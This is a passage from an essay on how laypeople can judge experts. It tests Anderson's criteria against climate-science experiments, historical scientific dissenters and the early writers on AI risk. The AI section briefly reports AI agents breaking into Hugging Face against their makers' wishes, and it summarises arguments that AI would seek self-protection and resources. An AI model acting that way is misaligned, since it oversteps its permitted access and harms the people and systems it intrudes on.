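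He also leaves open how people come to trust well. Douven and Kriegeskorte's *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust* offers one possible answer, using a model of reinforcement learning in which a learner repeats whatever has worked before. Trust could begin this way without the novice understanding the expert's field, as with Goldman's owner and the repaired air conditioner. But it needs feedback, which people can get on a repairman's work but not on predictions that humanity will or won't go extinct.

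Robert Simpson and Toby Handfield put a different case to Levy, in which the leader of a doomsday cult predicts that the world will end on a certain date and invents an excuse when it does not. They say his followers should notice this and stop believing him. Levy agrees that people should be critical, but rejects a general rule of distrusting anyone who seems to be explaining away a failure. Climate sceptics use such a rule when they say that scientists switched from "global warming" to "climate change" because of cold winters. Levy thinks laypeople can find flaws in expert testimony, but should be very slow to conclude that they have, and never do so without help from other experts.

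His example partly undermines his conclusion. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has had its name since 1988, so scientists did not adopt the phrase "climate change" to explain away later winters. A layperson can look this up without knowing any climatology. The cult leader's followers could also check whether he had mentioned his excuse before the date passed. Forecasters who say in advance what would make them change a date are much more credible than those who explain the change only afterwards.

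### A fabricated quotation

The easiest tests to defend against Levy are those that only involve checking whether something happened. For years, critics of climate science attributed the sentence "Unless we announce disasters no one will listen" to Sir John Houghton, who led the UN climate panel's scientific assessments. They usually cited his 1994 book on global warming. In 2010 The Independent reported that the sentence was not in the book and that Houghton denied ever saying it.

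Anyone with a copy of the book could have checked this. As Levy could point out, the reader still has to trust that the copy is genuine. But both sides accept the printed book as a record of what Houghton wrote, so relying on it favours neither. In this respect the book works like one of Nguyen's public licences. Levy's fifth step therefore applies to this test but does not weaken it.

Levy also answers that disputes don't last when the facts are easy to check. If a test could settle the matter, he writes, "we'd already have used it by now". This assumes that once someone has made a check, everybody hears about it. The National Academy of Sciences disowned the Oregon Petition in 1998, yet Robinson circulated it again in 2007 and collected thousands more signatures. Each year many people meet an old falsehood for the first time, without having heard that others checked it long ago.

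Checking whether a quotation is real doesn't settle what the speaker meant. Houghton had told a newspaper in 1995 that good environmental policy would require a disaster, and some of his critics cited this to argue that the invented sentence was close to what he thought. A reader can see that the two statements differ, because one expects a disaster to change people's minds and the other proposes announcing one, but this already takes some interpretation. Interpreting a real quotation takes more, as with the phrase "hide the decline", which did appear in Phil Jones's email. A reader who confirmed that would still have needed help from someone who knew about tree rings to understand it.

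A fabricated quotation also discredits only the people who invent it or keep using it after learning it is false. It provides very little evidence about the climate, and clever deceivers will avoid lies that are so easy to expose.

### What changes people's minds

Experiments give some idea of how people respond when someone else does the checking for them. Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2017) used the Oregon Petition in an experiment with 2,167 Americans recruited online. Participants estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming, before and after reading one or more messages. The table shows how much the average estimate changed.

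| What participants read | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 97% of climate scientists agree | +20 |
| The petition | −9 |
| The 97% figure and the petition | about 0 |
| The same, with a general warning that some groups use misleading tactics | +6.5 |
| The same, with a detailed warning about the petition | +13 |

The detailed warning said that some of the petition's signatures were fake, including those of Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls, and that fewer than 1% of the signers had a background in climate science. (The 12% that Anderson reports includes degrees in earth and environmental science generally.) This warning gave readers the result of Anderson's expertise test, and it preserved about two thirds of the effect of the 97% figure. The general warning, which just told people to be wary, preserved only about a third.

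These results count against Levy's suggestion that people have already taken in whatever is easy to check, since many participants had not. But they do not show that participants could have found the information themselves, or would have believed it from a source they disliked. The experiment also measured opinions within minutes of the messages, when people remember them best.

Learning about the scientific consensus on climate change affects people's estimates of scientific agreement much more than their own beliefs about the climate. Bojana Većkalov and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries and showed some of them the 97% figure. Afterwards, the average participant who had read it gave a higher estimate of scientific agreement than about 68% of those who had not. For belief in climate change itself, the equivalent figure was about 52%, where 50% would mean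 no effect. Many people already accepted that the climate was changing, so their belief had less room to increase. But some of the others must have learned what scientists think without changing their own views much, although Anderson advises people to accept a consensus.

John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) tested whether advocacy costs scientists the public's trust, as scientists often fear. They showed each of 1,235 Americans one of several statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a report of a finding to a call for a particular policy. Participants found him about as credible when he called for action on climate change as when he only described the evidence, but less credible when he recommended building more nuclear power stations. Anderson's list of bad signs does not include advocacy, so by her standards the participants were right not to hold it against him in general.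 Their reaction to nuclear power looks more like cultural cognition, because his qualifications and honesty had not changed.

### Can people learn to check sources?

Many students check a website by reading it closely, whereas professional fact-checkers soon leave it to find out what others say about the organisation behind it, a method Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew call lateral reading. In a study published in 2019, they observed ten fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluating websites. In one task, participants compared the sites of the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, and the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that broke away from the Academy over adoption by same-sex couples. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy's site more reliable, but only half the historians and a fifth of the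 students did.

The historians evaluate sources for a living, so their results support Levy's view that expertise does not transfer easily. The fact-checkers' results support Anderson, because they did not need to know any medicine, only where to look, which can be taught. Wineburg and colleagues (2022) compared high-school classes that received six lessons on lateral reading with classes that followed the usual curriculum. Among the 499 students, those who had the lessons improved significantly more at judging online sources. They took the tests as schoolwork, however, so the study doesn't show how often they would check a claim they wanted to be true.

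Folco Panizza and colleagues (2022) tried to separate ability from willingness in two experiments with 5,387 people. Participants judged whether scientific claims in social media posts were valid. Some saw a pop-up advising them to consult other websites and look beyond the first search results, and some received money for correct answers. Both made people check more. The money improved accuracy overall, but the pop-up did so only when participants did not know the source of the post. Paying people does not teach them how to check, so some of the mistakes must have come from not trying, as Anderson would expect. That the pop-up failed with familiar sources is closer to what Levy would predict, because people who already have an opinion of a source have less use for advice on how to form one.

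Searching online can also make people's judgments worse. Kevin Aslett and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments in which people judged whether recent news articles were true. In the first, people encouraged to search online were about 19% more likely to believe a false article than people who did not search. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sites, which can happen when someone searches for the article's own headline. Anderson's simple search worked for climate change in 2010, but when a false story is only a day or two old, there may be no good rebuttal online yet.

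### Nobody has tested this on AI

No published experiment appears to have asked laypeople to apply Anderson's tests, or any similar set, to people who warn of an AI catastrophe or who doubt the risk. The closest work measures what people fear, not whom they trust or why. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), for example, showed 10,800 people in Britain and the United States news headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The study did not test whether readers could tell which warnings were careful.

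The climate experiments would be easy to adapt. Researchers could write statements by equally qualified fictional AI scientists, and vary whether each scientist warns of extinction or dismisses the danger. They could separately vary the scientists' conduct, so that some answer a critic's objection and others misquote the critic or conceal a financial interest. Participants would be using the tests well if the conduct changed their ratings much more than the conclusion did. Nobody would need to know whether AI will cause a catastrophe, because the researchers would have chosen each scientist's conduct themselves.

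Such an experiment would be most informative if researchers first asked participants how dangerous they think AI is. If Brennan is right, people with strong opinions will excuse misconduct on their own side and notice it on the other. The researchers could then give half the participants a short lesson in lateral reading, or a reminder to check both sides equally, and see whether those participants judge the two sides more evenly.

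## Would scientists who were right against the consensus have failed?

Anderson advises laypeople to accept a consensus even if a handful of scientists dissent, but sometimes the dissenters are right. Old scientific disputes offer a way to check the tests because people now know who was right, which they don't yet know in the AI dispute. If the tests work, most dissenters who turned out to be right should have passed them, and most who turned out to be wrong should have failed.

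The check is fair only if it uses what people could have known at the time. It must also distinguish dissenters who rank low on expertise, often because they trained in another subject, from those who fail on responsibility.

### Alfred Wegener

In January 1912 Alfred Wegener, a 31-year-old German meteorologist, told a meeting of geologists that the continents had once been joined and had since drifted apart. His doctorate was in astronomy, and he had been reading geology seriously for about four months. According to the US Geological Survey, most leading geologists considered him an outsider meddling in their field. He was on the third step of Anderson's scale, or perhaps the fourth, because he knew a lot of geophysics.

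He did much better on responsibility. He took his theory to geologists first, published it in a leading geographical journal the same year, and revised his book on it three times. He removed an early mistake about the melting points of rocks from the third edition. He also predicted that surveys over several decades would show Greenland and Europe separating by about two metres a year. His figure was about a hundred times too high, but responsible dissenters should make predictions that can fail.

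NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* calls the reaction of the world's geologists "militantly hostile", apart from a few converts. The historian Naomi Oreskes, whose review of climate papers Anderson cites, describes a more divided profession, in which Americans were vitriolic, Europeans were more receptive, and the Harvard geologist Reginald Daly strongly defended the theory. In *Continental Drift*, Oreskes also rejects the usual explanation that Wegener lost because nobody could say what moved the continents. The British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that heat from radioactivity drives slow currents in the rock beneath the continents, which is roughly what geologists now believe. Many Americans objected instead to Wegener's method, because they thought he had started with a theory and then looked for evidence to support it.

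A layperson in the 1920s could have found respected geologists on both sides of the debate over continental drift. The older theory, that mountains form as the Earth cools and shrinks, was also in trouble, and Daly complained in 1921 of a "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building". Anderson would have advised suspending judgment, which was reasonable on the evidence of the time. But an American who treated the view of American geologists as the consensus would have rejected drift until the 1960s, when magnetic patterns in the sea floor confirmed that it was spreading.

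The responsibility test would not have exposed the weakness of the case against continental drift. Drift explained why similar fossils turn up on continents now far apart. In 1933 two American geologists answered that narrow strips of land had once linked the continents and later sunk. Oreskes points out that they had no evidence for these strips except the fossils they were trying to explain. But they had replied to the argument, so they would not have failed Anderson's test.

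### Ignaz Semmelweis

Ignaz Semmelweis is the most famous example of a doctor whose colleagues refused to believe him, and of the dissenters who were right, he most clearly fails the tests. In the 1840s Vienna's main hospital had two maternity clinics. Doctors and medical students, who also dissected corpses, worked in the first, and midwives worked in the second. Far more mothers died of childbed fever in the first. In 1847 Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying "cadaveric matter" on their hands, and had them wash their hands in a chlorine solution. In 1848, 1.27% of mothers in the first clinic died, a slightly lower rate than in the second.

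Semmelweis's credentials were good enough, since he was a qualified doctor working in obstetrics, which puts him on about the fifth step. He failed by hardly publishing. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson, 2025) describes how an ally published figures for the last seven months of 1847, when 3.04% of mothers died. Those months included a cluster of deaths after staff examined a woman with an infected tumour and then other patients. Nobody had washed between examinations, because Semmelweis had not yet realised that living patients could also be a source of infection.

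An error also seems to have made the earlier death rate look too low. His table gives 912 births for February 1847, but 312 fits the other months and the printed percentage. Using 912 puts the death rate before handwashing at 5.6% instead of 7.8%. Critics could dismiss a fall from 5.6% to about 3% as chance. A fall from 7.8% to 1.27%, the rate for 1848, would have been harder to dismiss, but Semmelweis did not publish the 1848 figures until 1861.

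Semmelweis wrote that he disliked polemics and had hoped to "leave it to time to break a path for the truth". Lynøe and colleagues describe 13 years of silence, although they also count seven papers on childbed fever between 1857 and 1860. Semmelweis had good answers to his critics that he could have given sooner. *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)* quotes the obstetrician Charles Meigs, who asked how a contagion could be deadly to new mothers and harmless to everybody else. Semmelweis knew that it could kill other people, because his male colleague Jakob Kolletschka had died after a student cut him during an autopsy, and Kolletschka's body showed the same signs of disease as the mothers'.

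Schreiner (2020) reports in *Ignaz Semmelweis* that when Semmelweis finally attacked his critics, he called them murderers and one of them a "medical Nero". These attacks were rude but not dialogically irrational, because his 1861 book included a long chapter on what his opponents had written. He fails the responsibility test because he took so long to publish.

Semmelweis's chief opponent in Vienna, his superior Johann Klein, did no better on the tests. In 1848 the medical faculty agreed to set up a commission to examine Semmelweis's results, but Klein protested, the ministry intervened, and the commission never started work. Klein and his colleagues also had a conflict of interest, since accepting the results would have meant admitting that doctors had caused thousands of deaths. A contemporary who applied the tests to both sides would have trusted neither and asked to see the figures.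 These would have been more useful than a judgment about either man, because anyone can count deaths.

Three of Vienna's leading medical professors supported Semmelweis, and Lynøe and colleagues say that many European doctors adopted his handwashing while rejecting his theory. An admiring reviewer in *Semmelweiss* (1910) thought it a great pity that he had not published more widely.

### Ulcers, crystals and cells

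Barry Marshall and Robin Warren are often cast as ignored geniuses too. Doctors used to blame stomach ulcers on acid and stress. Warren, an Australian pathologist, noticed a bacterium in samples of inflamed stomach lining, and he and Marshall came to believe it caused ulcers. *Publish or perish* sums up the reaction as "Nobody believed them."

Many doctors were sceptical in 1984, when the two men published their main paper in *The Lancet*. But the review *Helicobacter pylori-Induced Chronic Gastritis and Assessing Risks for Gastric Cancer* says that others acknowledged the connection within a few years. An expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for these ulcers in 1994, and the pair won a Nobel Prize in 2005. Ten years is not unusually long for doctors to test a claim that would change how they treat a common disease.

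Marshall and Warren would have passed the responsibility test. The Lasker Foundation's *Gut feeling* recounts that Marshall drank a broth full of the bacteria in July 1984. He published the result in a medical journal the next year. The drink inflamed his stomach but did not give him an ulcer, so the result supported only part of his theory.

A layperson who followed the consensus would have been wrong about ulcers for several years, and the error left patients on treatments that did not cure them. One who judged the consensus by counting papers would have been wrong for longer. *Quantifying Evidence for Competing Biomedical Hypotheses* (2026) describes a computer search of research abstracts in which ulcers became more strongly associated with bacteria than with stress only in 2001, seven years after the panel's recommendation. Old papers stay in the literature after their authors change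 their minds, so a panel's report can show a new consensus sooner than a count of papers can.

Dan Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist, had a similar experience. In 1982 he found a metal alloy whose atoms were arranged in a pattern that, according to textbooks, no crystal could have. The head of his research group asked him to leave, and a journal rejected his first paper. But in 1984 he and three colleagues published the finding in a leading physics journal. Within weeks, two theorists explained how such a pattern could arise, and other laboratories soon made similar alloys.

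Shechtman's best-known opponent was Linus Pauling, who had two Nobel Prizes and had done much to found the modern study of crystal structures. Pauling argued for years that Shechtman had misread ordinary crystals. Pauling ranked higher on Anderson's scale, so a layperson who went only by expertise would have chosen the wrong man. The responsibility test would have helped little, because both men published their arguments and answered criticism. Other laboratories settled the matter by repeating the work, and Shechtman won a Nobel Prize in 2011.

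Lynn Margulis also had trouble getting published. In 1967 she argued that mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, and chloroplasts, which let plants use sunlight, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. By her account, about fifteen journals rejected the paper before one accepted it. She was a young biologist on about the fifth step, and she kept submitting her work to experts, as the responsibility test requires. By the early 1980s, genetic comparisons had persuaded most biologists that she was right.

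Later in life Margulis doubted that HIV causes AIDS, which is Anderson's own example of a crackpot theory. A layperson who first heard of her in 2010 and applied that marker would have distrusted her on mitochondria, where she was right. This would have done little harm, because other biologists agreed with her by then and nobody needed to rely on her word. The marker is more useful as a warning about a speaker's new claims than as a reason to doubt old ones that other people have checked.

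### Dissenters who were wrong

Peter Duesberg is a hard case for the tests because he had better credentials than any of the dissenters who were right. He was a professor at Berkeley who had helped identify the first cancer-causing gene in a retrovirus, and the National Academy of Sciences elected him in 1986. HIV is a retrovirus, so he was on the eighth step when he argued in a cancer journal in 1987 that it does not cause AIDS. He had also put his case to experts before taking it to the public.

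The evidence against Duesberg soon became overwhelming. A British study of haemophiliacs found that those who had caught HIV from contaminated blood products died at a far higher rate than those who had not. From 1996, combinations of drugs that attack HIV sharply reduced deaths from AIDS. Duesberg still blamed AIDS on recreational drugs and on the medicines used to treat it. But he kept producing replies, so it is hard to show that he was dialogically irrational. Anderson's crackpot marker would not count against him on AIDS either, though it would on cancer.

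A layperson who trusted the consensus among AIDS researchers would have been right. South Africa's government ignored that consensus. President Thabo Mbeki put Duesberg on an advisory panel in 2000, and the government delayed providing HIV drugs. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths.

*Misplaced trust in expertise* uses the term "rogue experts" for competent people who keep making claims they can't adequately support. They are more dangerous than impostors because they have nearly all the signs of expertise that laypeople look for. An expert can be wrong without being rogue. In 1877 the astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli reported straight lines on Mars. They were an optical illusion, but his report was reasonable given the telescopes he had. Percival Lowell later announced that intelligent Martians had dug canals to carry water from the poles,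 and trained astronomers recognised at the time that the evidence did not support this. An expert who says that an unpopular idea is worth investigating can remain a reliable source even if the idea turns out to be false.

The tests would have worked best on Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, two respected chemists. On March 23, 1989, they announced at a University of Utah press conference that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. A journal had accepted their paper, but other scientists could not yet read it and had to work from news reports. Anderson names going to the press before experts as a marker of irresponsibility, so a layperson could have been suspicious on the first day. Neither man was a nuclear physicist, which put them on about the fourth step of expertise for the central claim. Physicists soon found serious faults in their radiation measurements,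 and most laboratories that tried to repeat the experiment failed. In 1990 a lawyer for Pons threatened to sue a physicist who had published negative results.

The table gives rough scores for all these dissenters, at the time when laypeople would have had to judge them.

| Dissenter | Step on the expertise scale | Responsibility test | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semmelweis, 1850s | 5 | Fail | Yes |
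| Wegener, 1920s | 3 or 4 | Pass | Yes |
| Margulis, 1967 | 5 | Pass | Yes |
| Marshall and Warren, 1984 | 5 | Pass | Yes |
| Shechtman, 1984 | 6 | Pass | Yes |
| Duesberg, 1987 | 8 | Pass | No |
| Duesberg, 2000 | 8 | Doubtful | No |
| Fleischmann and Pons, 1989 | 4 | Fail | No |

Expertise does not distinguish the dissenters who were right from those who were wrong in these cases, since the highest-ranked dissenter was wrong and the lowest-ranked was right. Responsibility distinguishes them somewhat better. But Anderson's advice to follow the consensus would have led laypeople to reject some dissenters who passed both tests, at least until the experts changed their minds.

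### Why famous cases mislead

These dissenters are famous, so they are not a representative sample. Scientists who overturn a consensus get prizes and biographies, while most who attack one and are wrong are soon forgotten. Someone who knows only the famous cases will greatly overestimate how often dissenters are right.

Relying on famous cases also distorts estimates of how often dissenters fail the tests. Dissenters who publish their data and answer critics are more likely to win people over, so history may have forgotten many who were right but behaved badly or had bad luck. Science-Based Medicine discusses John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor who may have discovered the bacterial cause of ulcers long before Marshall and Warren. He treated patients with antibiotics from the late 1950s, but a leading American journal rejected his paper, and few people outside medicine have heard of him. He fits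 the story of the ignored genius better than any of the dissenters who won. The mistaken dissenters people remember are also unrepresentative, because a press conference or a lawsuit makes a mistake more memorable. Both distortions make the responsibility test look more accurate than it is.

These stories often become neater with retelling. In the usual account of ulcers, the eminent gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer is blamed for ending interest in a bacterial cause, because his large study in the 1950s found no bacteria in the stomach. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analysed what researchers had written in the decade before his study and found that most had already given up on bacteria as a cause.

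### How much should a failure count?

Suppose, for illustration, that only 2% of the people who dissent from a well-established consensus are right, and that 30% of the correct dissenters and 80% of the mistaken ones fail the responsibility test. Of 1,000 such dissenters, 20 are right, and 6 of them fail the test. The other 980 are wrong, and 784 of them fail.

The test would have rejected nearly a third of the 20 winners, which a biographer studying only them could fairly criticize. But a layperson at the time would have had to judge all 1,000 dissenters. Of the 790 who failed the test, only 6 were right, or about 0.8%. Of the 210 who passed, 14 were right, or about 6.7%. Dissenters who pass are therefore more than three times as likely to be right as dissenters overall, but even then the consensus is right 14 times out of 15.

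The same results matter much more where experts are divided. If a layperson starts out giving a dissenter a 50% chance of being right, a failure lowers that chance to about 27% and a pass raises it to about 78%.

| Probability before the test | After a failure | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 27% | 78% |

Nobody knows how often correct and mistaken dissenters fail the test. To find out, historians would have to draw a random sample of past dissenters, including the forgotten ones, and score each without knowing who had turned out to be right. If 60% of correct dissenters and 70% of mistaken ones fail, the test is almost useless. A dissenter with an even chance of being right would still have a 46% chance after failing and only a 57% chance after passing.

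*Reconceptualizing peptic ulcers as a psychosomatic disorder*, published in May 2026, argues that the bacterium does not cause ulcers and calls Marshall's theory "A Cross-century Misconception". Publishing a detailed argument is responsible behaviour. But curing the infection prevents most ulcers in infected people from coming back, so the starting probability that the paper is right is very low, and a layperson with an ulcer should still take the antibiotics.

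### The early AI risk writers

Some of the first people to argue at length that AI could destroy humanity worked outside universities. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has no degree. In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, originally to build superhuman AI as soon as possible. Within a few years he changed his mind and argued that such a system would be extremely dangerous unless its makers first learned how to control its aims. Steve Omohundro, who had left a university post for industry, argued in 2008 that AI systems with almost any goal would have reason to protect themselves and acquire resources.

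A layperson who applied Anderson's tests in about 2010 would have got mixed results. Yudkowsky was on the bottom step of the expertise scale, though Omohundro, a former computer science professor, was much higher. AI researchers ranked above most of the early writers, but few had studied the question. Much of the early work appeared on blogs or in the institute's own reports instead of peer-reviewed journals, which counts against it. Several early writers, including Yudkowsky, were also enthusiastic about cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, and that counts against the work too.

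They did better at answering critics. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the institute and argued that donors should not support it. Yudkowsky and the institute's director both published detailed replies within about two months. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that he now took the danger from AI much more seriously. The replies are better evidence of this than his change of mind, which may have been due as much to AI's progress and the people he knew as to the replies.

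In 2010 there was no expert consensus for these writers to contradict, only a widespread assumption that the subject was not worth a serious researcher's time. So their position was closer to Wegener's than to Duesberg's, and Anderson would have advised suspending judgment. People who dismissed the writers for lacking degrees gave too much weight to credentials, the test that does worst in the historical cases.

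Later events have proved the early writers right on some points. The subject did deserve serious research, and Hinton and Bengio now share their worry. AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected, and systems have pursued goals in ways their makers did not want, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Other points remain unsettled or count against them. No AI system has taken control from people, let alone killed everyone. Many early writers expected advanced AI to come from designs quite unlike today's neural networks. Much of the institute's early mathematical research has had little influence on how companies train their models. Critics add that chatbots understand ordinary requests far better than the early warnings implied. Defenders answer that the worry was always whether a powerful system would care what people want, not whether it would understand them.

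An incident such as the Hugging Face break-in supports the early writers' view only to the extent that their view made it more likely than rival views did. Suppose their view implied a 90% chance of such an incident by now, and the view that engineers will fix failures as they appear implied a 60% chance. Someone who thought the two views equally likely should then raise their confidence in the early writers' view from 50% to 60%, a modest change for such a dramatic event.

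Selection also affects which outsiders people remember. In 2008 two men asked a court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The collider has been running for years, and hardly anyone remembers the lawsuit. People remember the outsiders who warned about AI because AI became important, so their success in choosing a subject is weak evidence of how often outsiders who predict catastrophe are right.

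## Do the tests protect scientific establishments from criticism?

A field's own members control access to most of the higher steps on Anderson's scale, through peer review, citations and prizes, so critics who think the whole field has gone wrong need its approval to count as experts. In 2010 Yudkowsky was on the bottom step, and the people who could have moved him up were mostly the AI researchers he was criticising. If this objection is right, laypeople who use the tests will side with a scientific establishment whether or not it deserves their trust.

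Suppose 70% of a field's newly qualified researchers accept its main theory and 30% doubt it. If its leaders promote 80% of those who accept the theory and 10% of those who doubt it, about 95% of the promoted researchers will accept it. A survey would then show agreement rising with expertise, as Doran and Zimmerman found in climate science. But the same pattern would appear if the theory were true and the best researchers were the most likely to see it. To tell the difference, a layperson needs evidence that the field's leaders do not control, such as the satellite records that confirmed CRU's findings.

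### Status and conduct

In *Deference to Experts*, Worsnip describes Anderson's criteria as "largely status-based". He distinguishes people whom the public treats as authorities from people who are reliably right. Laypeople can easily check status, but they can rarely check reliability, which is what shows that someone deserves to be believed. Someone who thinks climate science rewards only researchers who affirm global warming will not be impressed by those researchers' prizes.

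Worsnip's description fits the scale of expertise and the consensus test, which relies on people high on that scale. It fits the honesty and responsibility tests much less well. Nobody needs a field's approval to quote opponents accurately, disclose funding or answer an objection, and eminent professors can fail to do these things. CRU did badly on responsibility when it withheld its list of weather stations, although its critics ranked far lower in expertise. But two of Anderson's responsibility markers favour the establishment. A field's own members review the papers that critics submit to its journals, and established scientists have usually rejected the theories that the public regards as crackpot.

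Sometimes the critic has the status. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a gastroenterologist at a London hospital, published a study of twelve patients in *The Lancet*, suggesting that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine could cause autism. According to Irzik and Kurtulmus, in *What Is Epistemic Public Trust in Science?*, he had not told the journal that he was involved in a patent application for a new measles vaccine, or that he had received money to investigate the link in support of a lawsuit against vaccine makers. Brian Deer, a journalist, exposed the legal funding in 2004. Deer was at the bottom of Anderson's scale, but he could apply her first test of honesty to a doctor near the top.

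The case also shows an establishment becoming easier to check. Britain's Medical Research Council soon rejected Wakefield's claim, but its first two reports gave laypeople little information for deciding whether to trust the scientists involved. Its 2001 report listed the scientists' credentials and possible conflicts of interest, and considered laypeople's questions from the start.

As a compromise, Worsnip suggests treating people with recognised status as experts unless there are strong reasons to think them unreliable. The honesty and responsibility tests can supply such reasons, so they limit the protection status gives.

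### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, heavy rain left radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria, in northern England. In June the government banned farmers there from moving or slaughtering their sheep. Officials expected the ban to last three weeks, but the last restrictions didn't end until 2012.

The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that officials had repeatedly ignored the farmers' knowledge. Officials based their forecast on clay soils, which bind caesium, but grass kept absorbing it from the peaty soil of the hills. They advised farmers to keep their sheep in the cleaner valleys for longer, although the farmers knew there wasn't enough grass there. Scientists fenced in some sheep to test whether spreading a clay mineral on the ground would reduce contamination. Farmers warned that hill sheep do badly in pens,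 and the scientists later abandoned the experiment.

The farmers also suspected that some of the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Officials insisted that it came from Chernobyl. Scientists later attributed about half of it to other sources, including the fire and nuclear weapons tests.

Anderson's scale would have ranked the farmers at the lowest level, but Anderson reserves it for technical questions and allows for local knowledge like theirs. It is hard to tell which questions are purely technical. How long sheep will stay contaminated, for example, depends partly on where they graze, even though it sounds like a question for radiation scientists.

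Her test for dogmatism has a related gap. It counts only objections from people with relevant expertise, so officials who assume that farmers have none can ignore their objections and still pass. A layperson can close this gap by checking what an objection is about before checking the objector's qualifications, because a farmer can know how sheep behave in a pen without having a degree.

The farmers needed scientists to measure the caesium, but they could see when the three weeks were up that the forecast had failed, and they could ask officials to explain why. A layperson who checked track records and responses to criticism would have had good reason to doubt the officials' next forecast.

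Avitabile and Demichelis cite a much deadlier example from north-east Italy. Local people warned that the slopes above the new Vajont dam were unstable, but scientists disregarded their warnings. In 1963 a landslide there killed almost 2,000 people. Famous cases like this, like those of vindicated dissenters, do not show how often local warnings are right.

### Using experts without trusting them

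The philosopher Paul Feyerabend wanted laypeople to have much more power over experts. Avitabile and Demichelis quote his advice, from *Science in a Free Society* (1978), to "use experts, but never to trust them". Brown's *Against Expertise* examines Feyerabend's claim that a free society should not give scientific experts any special authority. Feyerabend's model was the jury, which hears expert witnesses under cross-examination and then decides for itself.

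Brown considers this a serious challenge to philosophers who think science cannot be free of values but still needs expert judgment. If experts' judgments depend partly on their values, citizens who defer to them may accept those values along with the facts.

Nobody can follow Feyerabend's advice completely. A juror who distrusts one toxicologist has to rely on another, or at least on the laboratory that tested the blood. Feyerabend admired the Chinese government's decision in the 1950s to make hospitals use traditional medicine, against the wishes of doctors trained in Western medicine. An ancient remedy later led Tu Youyou, a Chinese chemist, to artemisinin, an important malaria drug. But her team found it by testing more than 380 herbal extracts on infected mice, because government support couldn't show which remedies worked.

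Avitabile and Demichelis see their own proposal as a milder version of this advice. They propose that experts give reasons which citizens can put to other experts. Citizens still end up trusting someone, but no expert's judgment is final.

### Groups with reason to distrust science

Some people have better reasons than others to be suspicious of scientists. Irzik and Kurtulmus, citing the feminist philosophers Heidi Grasswick and Naomi Scheman, give the example of the Tuskegee experiments. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service observed several hundred Black men with syphilis without telling them what they had, and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard treatment. Irzik and Kurtulmus conclude that African Americans may be justified in demanding more evidence of a medical scientist's honesty than people without this history.

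Suppose one patient starts out 90% confident that a health agency is being honest, and another starts at 60% because of how doctors treated her family. Both then see evidence that is four times as probable if the agency is honest as it would be if the agency were dishonest. The first patient's confidence should rise to 97%, and the second's to 86%. To reach 97%, the second patient would need evidence that is 24 times as probable if the agency is honest. Both are reasoning correctly, so Anderson's tests need not lead everyone to the same degree of trust.

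Scientists can also know less about some groups without being dishonest. From 1977 to 1993 the US Food and Drug Administration advised drug companies to keep most women who could become pregnant out of early trials. A woman could reasonably be less sure than a man that the results applied to her, however eminent the researchers were. Feminist philosophers such as Helen Longino argue that diversity among researchers makes science more objective by limiting their prejudices. Anderson values a diverse consensus for much the same reason.

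Worsnip raises a political version of the worry. Education is unequally distributed, so telling everyone to defer to experts often means telling disadvantaged people to defer to privileged ones. Some philosophers reply that disadvantaged people are the experts on their own oppression, but Worsnip notes that they have had little chance to become experts on many other subjects.

He also argues that a theory that all the experts are biased justifies ignoring them only if there is good reason to believe it. The Tuskegee records are good evidence for distrusting the Public Health Service. They justify asking more of its successors, but they don't make someone who sells an alternative to vaccines any more reliable. Worsnip suggests that people who distrust official experts should examine the sources they prefer just as critically.

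### Who decides which mistakes are worse?

A scientist who passes all of Anderson's tests may still be more willing than the public to risk a particular kind of mistake. Irzik and Kurtulmus illustrate this with a teacher whose two assistants supervise an exam in separate rooms. Each reports a student for cheating. The teacher considers both assistants honest and competent, but is especially worried about accusing an innocent student. The first assistant shares this worry, while the second cares more about catching every cheat. The teacher should be more willing to act on the first assistant's report.

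The difference comes from how sure each assistant needs to be. Let p be the probability that the student cheated, F the harm of a false accusation and M the harm of missing a cheat. Accusing the student does less expected harm than staying silent only if

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed cheat, the assistant should be more than 90% sure before reporting anyone. If the two mistakes are equally bad, 50% is enough.

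Irzik and Kurtulmus call trust in a source's honesty and reliable methods "basic". Where public welfare is at stake, trust becomes "enhanced" if scientists also weigh the possible errors as the public would and the public has reason to believe that they do. Anderson's tests offer little help in judging whether scientists weigh errors this way, because the tests were designed to show whether research is reliable.

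Scientists could avoid part of the problem by reporting a probability and letting the public decide what to do about it. An assistant who says "I am 60% sure" leaves the decision to the teacher. But researchers make many choices before they have a probability to report, such as which data to discard, and those choices can also make one kind of error more likely than the other.

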